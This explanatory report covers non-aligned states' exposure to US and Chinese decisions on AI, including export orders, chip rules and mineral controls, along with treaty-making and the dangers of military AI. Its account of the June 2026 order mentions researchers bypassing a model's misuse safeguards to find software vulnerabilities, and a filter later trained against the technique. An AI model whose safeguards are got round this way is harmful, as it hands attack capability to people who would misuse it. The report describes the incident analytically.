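# Non-aligned and smaller states: their exposure to great-power decisions on AI and their influence on arms treaties

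## Which countries are non-aligned, and how is an arms treaty made?

A non-aligned state is a country outside the alliance systems of the United States, China and Russia. Such countries have had little part in the decisions that shape civilian or military artificial intelligence (AI). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading general-purpose models, while the risks of those models spread worldwide. Arms treaty talks are one of the few settings in which countries without a technology negotiate as the formal equals of those that have it.

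### From Bandung to Belgrade

Non-alignment as a diplomatic programme dates from the Cold War. In April 1955 the prime ministers of Burma, Ceylon, India, Indonesia and Pakistan hosted a conference of 29 Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia. Most were Asian because, according to the Non-Aligned Movement's *History*, colonial powers still controlled most of Africa.

Not all the countries at the 1955 Asian-African Conference were non-aligned in the later sense. Communist China attended, as did Japan and Turkey, both allies of the United States. Pakistan, one of the hosts, had signed an American-backed defence pact the year before. The conference's final communiqué reads like a compromise among them. The delegates upheld every nation's right to defend itself alone or with others, but in the next of their ten principles they rejected collective defence arrangements that serve "the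 particular interests of any of the big powers". They also wanted a ban on nuclear weapons under international control, a halt to nuclear tests until states agreed on such a ban, and more Asian and African seats on the UN Security Council.

Six years later, Presidents Tito of Yugoslavia and Nasser of Egypt proposed a summit of non-aligned countries, and delegates met in Cairo in June 1961 to decide whom to invite. *Belgrade*, an eyewitness pamphlet on the summit by the American disarmament campaigner Homer Jack, reproduces the five criteria they adopted. A country had to follow an independent policy of coexistence and non-alignment, or be moving towards one, and it had to support movements for national independence. It could not belong to a multilateral military alliance "concluded in the context of great power conflicts". Bilateral military agreements, regional defence pacts and foreign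 bases were ruled out only if they were made in that same context. A government could therefore host a great power's troops and still qualify, as long as it had not let them in as part of a conflict between the great powers.

Twenty-five countries attended the founding summit of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) in Belgrade in September 1961. Their leaders declared that they "do not wish to form a new bloc and cannot be a bloc". They also wanted non-aligned states at every future world disarmament conference and non-aligned inspectors on the teams that would check compliance. As the leaders gathered, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. Jack, who sympathised with the Movement, thought that they failed to judge this independently and accused them of a double standard in Moscow's favour.

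The Non-Aligned Movement's membership grew with decolonisation. According to the movement's *Uganda in the NAM*, 47 member states attended the second summit, in Cairo in 1964. The movement noted that nearly half of the world's independent countries had taken part.

### The Movement today

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, lists 121 members in its profile *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*. Uganda, which chairs the Movement, used the same figure in the Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025). The Movement's *Delegate's Handbook* (2025) lists 120: 53 in Africa, 39 in Asia and the Pacific, 26 in the Americas and two in Europe. The country missing from the handbook is African, probably South Sudan.

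The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) has no charter or permanent secretariat. The country that chairs it runs its affairs and speaks for the group in UN bodies. In March 2026, Uganda spoke for both the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) and China in the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. In April, it delivered the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members reach common positions by consensus, which NTI explains requires substantial agreement but not unanimity in NAM practice. This allows 121 governments to reach common positions, but their joint statements can hide real differences.

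The Movement's political weight is harder to judge than its size. NTI counted 35 heads of state at the 2012 summit and only ten in 2016. More than 30 delegations came to Belgrade in September 2026 for the Movement's 65th anniversary, according to Xinhua's *Belgrade meeting marks 65th anniversary of Non-Aligned Movement* (2026). President John Mahama of Ghana argued there for "positive neutrality" and urged the countries of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, to use their numbers to achieve diplomatic results.

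### Members, observers, neutrals and allies

Not every member of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) is non-aligned. India, Indonesia, South Africa and Singapore are members, and none has a mutual defence treaty with a great power, although Singapore lets American forces use its bases. Other members have great-power allies. Belarus belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, North Korea has defence treaties with China and Russia, and the Philippines has one with the United States.

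Some countries with non-aligned policies are only observers of the Non-Aligned Movement. The Movement's technical cooperation centre in Jakarta, NAM CSSTC, lists 18 observers in *Observer Country*. They include Brazil and Mexico, but also China and Russia, so observer status doesn't show whether a country is non-aligned.

Austria is neutral under a constitutional law of 1955, and Ireland is neutral by long-standing policy. Both stay out of NATO, the US-led military alliance, and count as militarily non-aligned, although as members of the European Union they share its markets and AI legislation with many NATO members. Canada, which belongs to NATO, and Japan, which relies on a security treaty with the United States, are allied middle powers. NAM invites some outsiders as guests, including Austria and Canada, but according to NAM CSSTC's *Guest Observer*, guests attend only the opening and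 closing ceremonies and have no right to join the deliberations.

"Middle power" has no agreed definition. Schwab and colleagues note in their literature review that scholars of international relations variously consider material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how a government describes itself. The term usually refers to a state with real economic or diplomatic weight but far less than the United States or China. Writers on AI often narrow it to the most advanced economies outside those two countries, which are mostly US allies. Schwab and colleagues found that too narrow because it leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study's sample. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can use its market, regional influence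 or regulation to exert some control over how companies deploy AI models.

Writers on weapons define "middle powers" differently again. Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, counts Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Turkey as middle powers, and Turkey is a member of NATO. A conclusion about the influence of "middle powers" may therefore be based on Canada and Japan and have little bearing on Indonesia. "Smaller states" is the broadest of these terms and covers every country except the great powers, whatever its alignment. The great powers in arms control are the United States, China and Russia, but in frontier AI they are only the United States and China.

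### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many tasks, such as writing software and analysing images, whereas older systems did one. Developers train them by having a computer process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model to improve its predictions.

The specialised chips and data centres that do this work, and later run the finished model for users, are called compute. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. California's frontier AI law of 2025, Senate Bill 53, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, and Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it, based on estimates of their compute.

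Few countries can cross that line because it takes so much computing power. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to complete 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need just under four months. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as chips and the best models improve.

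### How states make a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law and intended to be binding. States may also call such an agreement a convention, protocol or charter, but the label normally has no overriding legal effect, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*.

Work on an arms treaty begins when one or more governments persuade others to put a problem on the agenda, either in an existing forum or at a conference of their own. Companies and campaign groups may press for these talks and often attend them. However, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that in AI diplomacy, states keep the decisive say over agendas and negotiations.

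Talks about a problem can go on for years without producing an agreement. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, for example. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition excludes software that only proposes targets to an officer, who then decides on each attack. Governments do not agree on the wording of the definition. China supports a ban, but Hoppenbrouwers observes that its definition is narrow enough to exclude the systems that armies are likely to use in battle.

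Before states can start drafting an agreement, they need a negotiating mandate, which authorises the drafting and fixes what kind of agreement it should be. Delegations fight hard over the mandate's wording because "legally binding instrument" commits them to work on a treaty, while vaguer language leaves room for a declaration. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, governments have kept that point open. In November 2023 they asked an expert group to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, and their November 2026 decision to have experts draw up a text also leaves undecided whether the rules will be legally binding.

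Drafting comes next. Usually the chair circulates a text, delegations propose changes, and disputed words stay in brackets until someone gives way.

Adoption then fixes the treaty's wording. Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses another rule. If 150 states vote at a conference, 100 can adopt a treaty over the objections of the other 50. Many arms control forums instead work by consensus, which lets any participating state block a decision by objecting.

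Adopting a treaty's text does not by itself bind any state. Governments next sign the text, but if the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet make them parties. Signatories must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.

Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. In many countries the legislature has to approve first; in the United States that takes two thirds of the senators present. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

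The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty becomes law for the states that have accepted it. Negotiators write the condition for this into the text. It is usually a set number of ratifications, but it can also include ratification by particular countries. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it.

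Every stage of making a treaty depends on consent. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* distinguishes a "party", which has consented to a treaty that is in force for it, from a "third State", which is not a party and on which the treaty imposes no duties without its agreement. A hundred countries can therefore ban a weapon among themselves without legally restricting the arsenals of the United States, Russia and China, if those three stay out. However, a rule can slowly become customary international law if states in general come to follow it because they regard it as law, and it can then bind countries that never ratified the treaty.

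Political declarations are easier to obtain because governments give up less. According to the United Nations guide, negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend no legal obligation, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But a document's legal status depends on what the states intended, and some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong. Most of the international commitments on AI that Natorski surveys are soft law, meaning promises without legal force.

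### What three forums can decide

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), concluded in 1980, has 128 parties. Its separate protocols regulate particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two. The parties can set up expert groups, give them mandates and adopt new protocols, all by consensus. A rule on autonomous weapons could become a new protocol. Some countries of the Global South, including some of the smallest states, don't belong to the convention and so have no vote in its decisions.

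The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. All 193 UN members sit on it with one vote each, and it adopts draft resolutions by majority before the full Assembly votes on them. Neither body can impose arms rules on a state, because Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. But the Assembly can commission reports, open consultations and convene a treaty conference without the great powers' approval. In December 2016, it voted to convene the talks that produced the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

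The Security Council can bind every UN member, including those that voted against a measure or had no seat. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). Governments at Bandung and Belgrade had called for wider representation, which they partly gained in 1965 when the Council grew from eleven seats to fifteen, though none of the new seats has a veto.

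## How can a decision in Washington or Beijing cut a country off from AI?

Most countries get advanced AI from abroad, through a supply chain that runs from chip designers to the firms that answer users' requests over the internet. A government with legal power over one company in that chain can interrupt the supply to everyone further down. How soon a country is affected depends on what is cut off. Its existing data centres keep running if new chips stop arriving, but work that relies on a model stops the same day if the developer switches it off.

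### From the chip to the user

American companies design most of the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia sells the largest share, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, produces far fewer.

TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the chips based on advanced American designs. It prints them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that the chips need. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, a stage that others depend on and cannot quickly replace. None of them is in the United States, but Washington still has power over them because it claims jurisdiction over many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. TSMC may therefore need a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship a chip from Taiwan to a third country.

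The finished chips go mostly to data centres in two countries. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset in March 2025, China had 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 percent. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

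Models are just as concentrated. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) attributed 40 notable models of 2024 to American institutions, 15 to Chinese and three to European. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest models that anyone could download came from China.

Few customers hold a copy of a leading American model. Most send requests to computers run by the developer or by a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Hosting the data centre does not change this much, because an American company that owns a data centre in Nairobi must obey orders from Washington as well as Kenyan law. Most countries depend on some part of the American supply chain, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and others prefer Chinese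 models that they can run themselves.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to grow lopsided, whereas economists had often assumed that trade makes countries depend on each other more or less equally. In Farrell and Newman's account, newcomers connect to whichever bank, exchange or company already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and the institutions to use that authority.

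Farrell and Newman distinguished the "panopticon effect", in which the state uses the hub to watch what passes through it, from the "chokepoint effect", in which the state shuts others out. Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

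The developer of an AI model that runs only on its own or its cloud partners' computers can both see how customers use it and refuse to serve them. Anthropic was already keeping customers' data from its newest public model for 30 days to detect misuse when its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) appeared. It later promised to give the US government its reports on threats before publishing them. The information is held where American authorities can reach it and other governments cannot, though this falls far short of letting Washington read foreign ministries' requests.

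One limit of the theory is that a state that uses a hub against others gives them a reason to build an alternative, and some hubs are easier to replace than others. Unlike a new payment system, which is of little use to a bank until others join, a new AI model can be useful to a ministry even if no other ministry uses it.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic first showed its Mythos model in April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding software flaws, the company offered a preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems. About 200 organisations eventually had access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

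On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

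Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud division announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Customers who used the models through a data centre in their own country also lost access.

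The cause was a dispute within the United States. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an administration official who said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to the company said officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it, according to a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The same report says Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

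#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. He relied on two powers. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, covers goods that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision before.

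The regulation concerns named countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. It is also doubtful that access to a model is an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not one. A user of Fable 5 sees its answers but not its source code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to reply that a rival could train its own model on enough of those answers. It finds this argument a stretch, because the regulations do not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release of it.

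On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick twelve questions about the order, none of them about governments or users abroad (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later but has not given up its argument for them. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the order had gone through no review by other agencies and had needed none (S&P Global, 2026).

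#### Who lost access

Every country lost access to Fable 5. It is harder to establish who lost Mythos, because Anthropic did not publish a full list of who had it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) names NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among those cut off. ENISA probably lost only an offer of access, since an ENISA source had told Agence Europe that its access was "not yet confirmed". Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older preview.

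Britain, one of America's closest allies, asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites one unnamed source who gave the request "zero chance". Officials indicated that any relief would probably come for all countries together.

India is the most important non-aligned case. According to The Wire, it accounts for 5.8 percent of the use of Anthropic's Claude.ai, second only to the United States. Days before the order, Indian media had reported that India was among the few countries with access to the Mythos preview. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) later cited unnamed sources who said the Indian users included some government agencies. The order did not name the preview, so India's only certain loss was Fable 5. Being an American ally therefore made no difference in the first two weeks.

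#### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. Other countries got Fable 5 back as a result of these concessions to the US government, but there is no sign that their own lobbying brought this about.

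Mythos 5 stayed with approved American organisations for longer. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA started testing it only in September, after months of negotiation. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute received, although the institute had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original. No export order was in force at the time, so a foreign government can be shut out without one.

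The Commerce Department can also withdraw access again whenever it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set such controls instead of having them imposed. The Emirates belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, but it hosts American forces and much of its economic policy depends on American chips. Sharaf was asking for a say in how the American system is run, which few non-aligned countries could expect to get.

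### Chip rules and third countries

Washington had controlled chips for years before it tried to control models. Its October 2022 restrictions targeted China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have covered the whole world. It had three tiers:

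| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Ireland and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Austria and Poland | Capped for each country |
| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | In effect barred |

The tiers did not follow alliances closely. Ireland, which is neutral, was in the top tier, while Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier with neutral Austria. But nearly every non-aligned country outside Europe was in the middle or bottom tier.

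The basic cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027. A chip's units are its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,824 units, so the cap allowed about 50,000 H100s. Running together at full speed, they could complete the 10^26 operations that California's law uses to define a frontier model in a little over three weeks, though in practice it would take perhaps two months. The cap would therefore have let a rich middle-tier country train a model of the 2025 generation, but would have kept it from following the leaders as they moved to clusters several times that size.

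Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards the cap, and a government could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company that passed a security review could buy far more. American cloud companies could build data centres in middle-tier countries, but each could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one of them. A middle-tier state would have found it easier to rent computing power from an American company than to own a large cluster.

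The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, complaining that it would have reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. It then negotiated with countries one by one. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. The rule's caps were unequal, but any government could read them and plan. Bargaining favours states with money, cheap energy and something Washington wants. Many poorer countries need no licence for chips, but the price and a lack of electricity keep them from buying.

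A newer rule restricts whom a foreign data centre may serve. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. The American rule now affects which customers operators can take in Malaysia, a non-aligned country whose data centre industry has grown quickly, partly because of Chinese demand.

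### China's controls on minerals

China can apply the most pressure at the start of the supply chain. It refined about 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94 percent of the strongest permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. It also produces nearly all primary gallium, which goes into power electronics, and much of the germanium used in optical fibre. Beijing has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023.

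In April 2025, in retaliation for American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, including those, such as India, that had no part in the tariff dispute. Reuters reported that within two months Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, had cut its near-term production target for its first electric car by about two thirds because it could not get enough magnets.

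China went further in October 2025, with rules closely modelled on the American ones. A factory anywhere in the world would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would have examined applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. After Presidents Trump and Xi reached a deal that month, Beijing suspended these worldwide rules for a year but left the April licences in place.

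Mineral controls affect AI slowly. Most countries import finished servers, so a shortage would mean higher prices and late deliveries for them, and it would hardly affect data centres that are already running. China could also restrict AI itself. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms and speech recognition, to its list of restricted exports, and it could stop its companies from releasing new models abroad.

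### Do open models and rival suppliers reduce the risk?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. No government can recall the copies. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the June order with American attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which failed once strong encryption was freely available everywhere. It also notes that, unlike encryption, leading models run on their developers' computers and need far more hardware.

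The June case offers some evidence for the optimists. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws and could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. Moonshot is known for releasing its Kimi models with open weights. However, Anthropic wanted to show that the order was unnecessary, and it said the Amazon technique had not brought out the abilities that set Mythos apart. Kimi could match what got past Fable 5's safeguards, which is much less than what Mythos 5 can do.

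The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The lag was still a matter of months in late 2026, although the leading American laboratories also had stronger models that they had not released. A country loses little by using a model that is half a year old for translation, office work or most programming. The lag matters more for defending a power grid, because the attackers may have a newer model.

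A country also needs chips to run a model it has downloaded. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H100 chips, which a ministry can afford. Serving millions of citizens takes thousands of chips, and a government buying that many faces the same licence requirements and prices as any other buyer.

Switching between American suppliers helps even less. The European Commission had access to an OpenAI cybersecurity model while it waited for Mythos, but that June OpenAI was limiting the release of its next models at the US government's request. Huawei's chips are an alternative, but they are only partly outside American control. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could break American export rules. The warning originally included the words "anywhere in the world",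 which the department later removed.

Chinese open models also depend partly on decisions in Washington. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, unnamed sources told *The Business Times* (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). Countries that rely on its models would keep the copies they have but wait longer for better ones.

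## How does great-power military AI endanger countries outside the rivalry?

Military AI can kill people even in countries that neither build nor buy it. A foreign army may use it on their territory, or it may help start a nuclear war whose smoke ruins their harvests. Some writers also fear that a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people will end in war or leave one of them dominant. The evidence for the danger from foreign armies comes from wars. The case for the nuclear danger depends on simulations and past false alarms, and the case for the danger from the race is almost entirely theoretical.

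### Drones in Libya and Sudan

Journalists often describe a 2020 attack in Libya, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, as the first by an autonomous weapon. Turkey was backing the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, while Russia and the United Arab Emirates supported its rival, the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that after the government's troops went on the offensive that spring, drones "hunted down" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target, as one of the autonomous weapons involved, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

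The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself. It attributed the attacks to remotely piloted drones or autonomous weapons, without specifying which weapon hit which target. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not report a confirmed death from the Kargu-2 either. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The panel did list the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations of the embargo, so there is much stronger evidence that the drone was in Libya than that it was used autonomously.

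The Kargu-2's supplier was not a great power, so an agreement among the United States, China and Russia would not have kept the weapon out of Libya. A binding UN embargo also failed to keep it out.

The evidence from Sudan, another NAM member, is weaker still. Since the war there began in April 2023, the army has flown Turkish and Iranian drones, and its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, have used Chinese-made ones. Long-range attack drones struck Port Sudan in May 2025. With drones of this type, a person normally selects the target by entering its coordinates. Investigators have documented many deadly drone strikes in Sudan, but there is no good public evidence of a weapon choosing its own targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would have good reason to publicise such a case, but its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) does not mention Sudan. The briefing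 gives Ukraine as an example of autonomous weapons in use and links other military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran belongs to NAM, and its 2025 partnership treaty with Russia does not commit either country to defend the other. But Iran has been an adversary of the United States for decades, so its experience is a poor guide to the risks for a country such as Indonesia.

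The attackers in the Iran war hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that shows satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one display, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude model, part of the system, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

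Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said people made the final decision on every target. If so, a treaty covering only autonomous weapons would not restrict Maven.

#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its account comes mainly from anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

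According to these officials, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Military staff therefore entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier wars, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes.

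Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian harm prevention teams by roughly 90 percent. The team at Cooper's headquarters shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school.

The officials said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Military Times cites former military officials who also blamed people, not AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. It is also not known whether Claude ranked this site, or whether a slower review would have caught the mistake.

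Armies made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps. AI most plausibly contributed to the Minab strike by speeding up targeting, which let planners approve far more targets than they could carefully check. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that software could also have helped prevent the strike.

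A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Iran. It concluded that American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission could hold a state responsible without determining what the software did. Iran cannot determine that either, because the relevant records belong to the American military.

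### How AI could shorten a nuclear crisis

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive in less than half that time. Officers must first decide whether a warning from satellites or radar is real, so a president may have only minutes to respond. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm partly because a real attack would have involved many more. The sensors had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

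AI could sort such data faster and give leaders more time to think, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear it could leave them less. Once one side's forces can plan and strike in minutes, the other side has to react as quickly and may hand more of the work to machines. At the extreme, a government might let software decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system, built to allow retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders, is a partial precedent. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground.

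AI could also increase the pressure to launch early. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side keeping enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike, which is why the great powers hide missiles in submarines and move them on trucks. If a government fears that AI can help its rival find those weapons, it has a reason to use them before it loses them. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to defeat even a search by a superintelligent system. But even an unfounded fear could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

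The United States and China have said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a leader could still be misled by a false report that AI helped to produce. Such an error may already have happened. According to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, CNN reported in September 2026 that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the mistake only after they had moved forces to compel an inspection, and one source said it had nearly started a war. This is a third-hand account of anonymous claims. The incident involved no nuclear alert, and there is no public evidence that AI has ever caused one.

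### How a distant nuclear war would cause hunger

A nuclear war could kill people in countries that no missile reaches. Burning cities produce soot, and rain cannot wash out soot that rises into the stratosphere, above the clouds. If enough soot got that high, it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. The weather would become colder and drier, and crops would fail.

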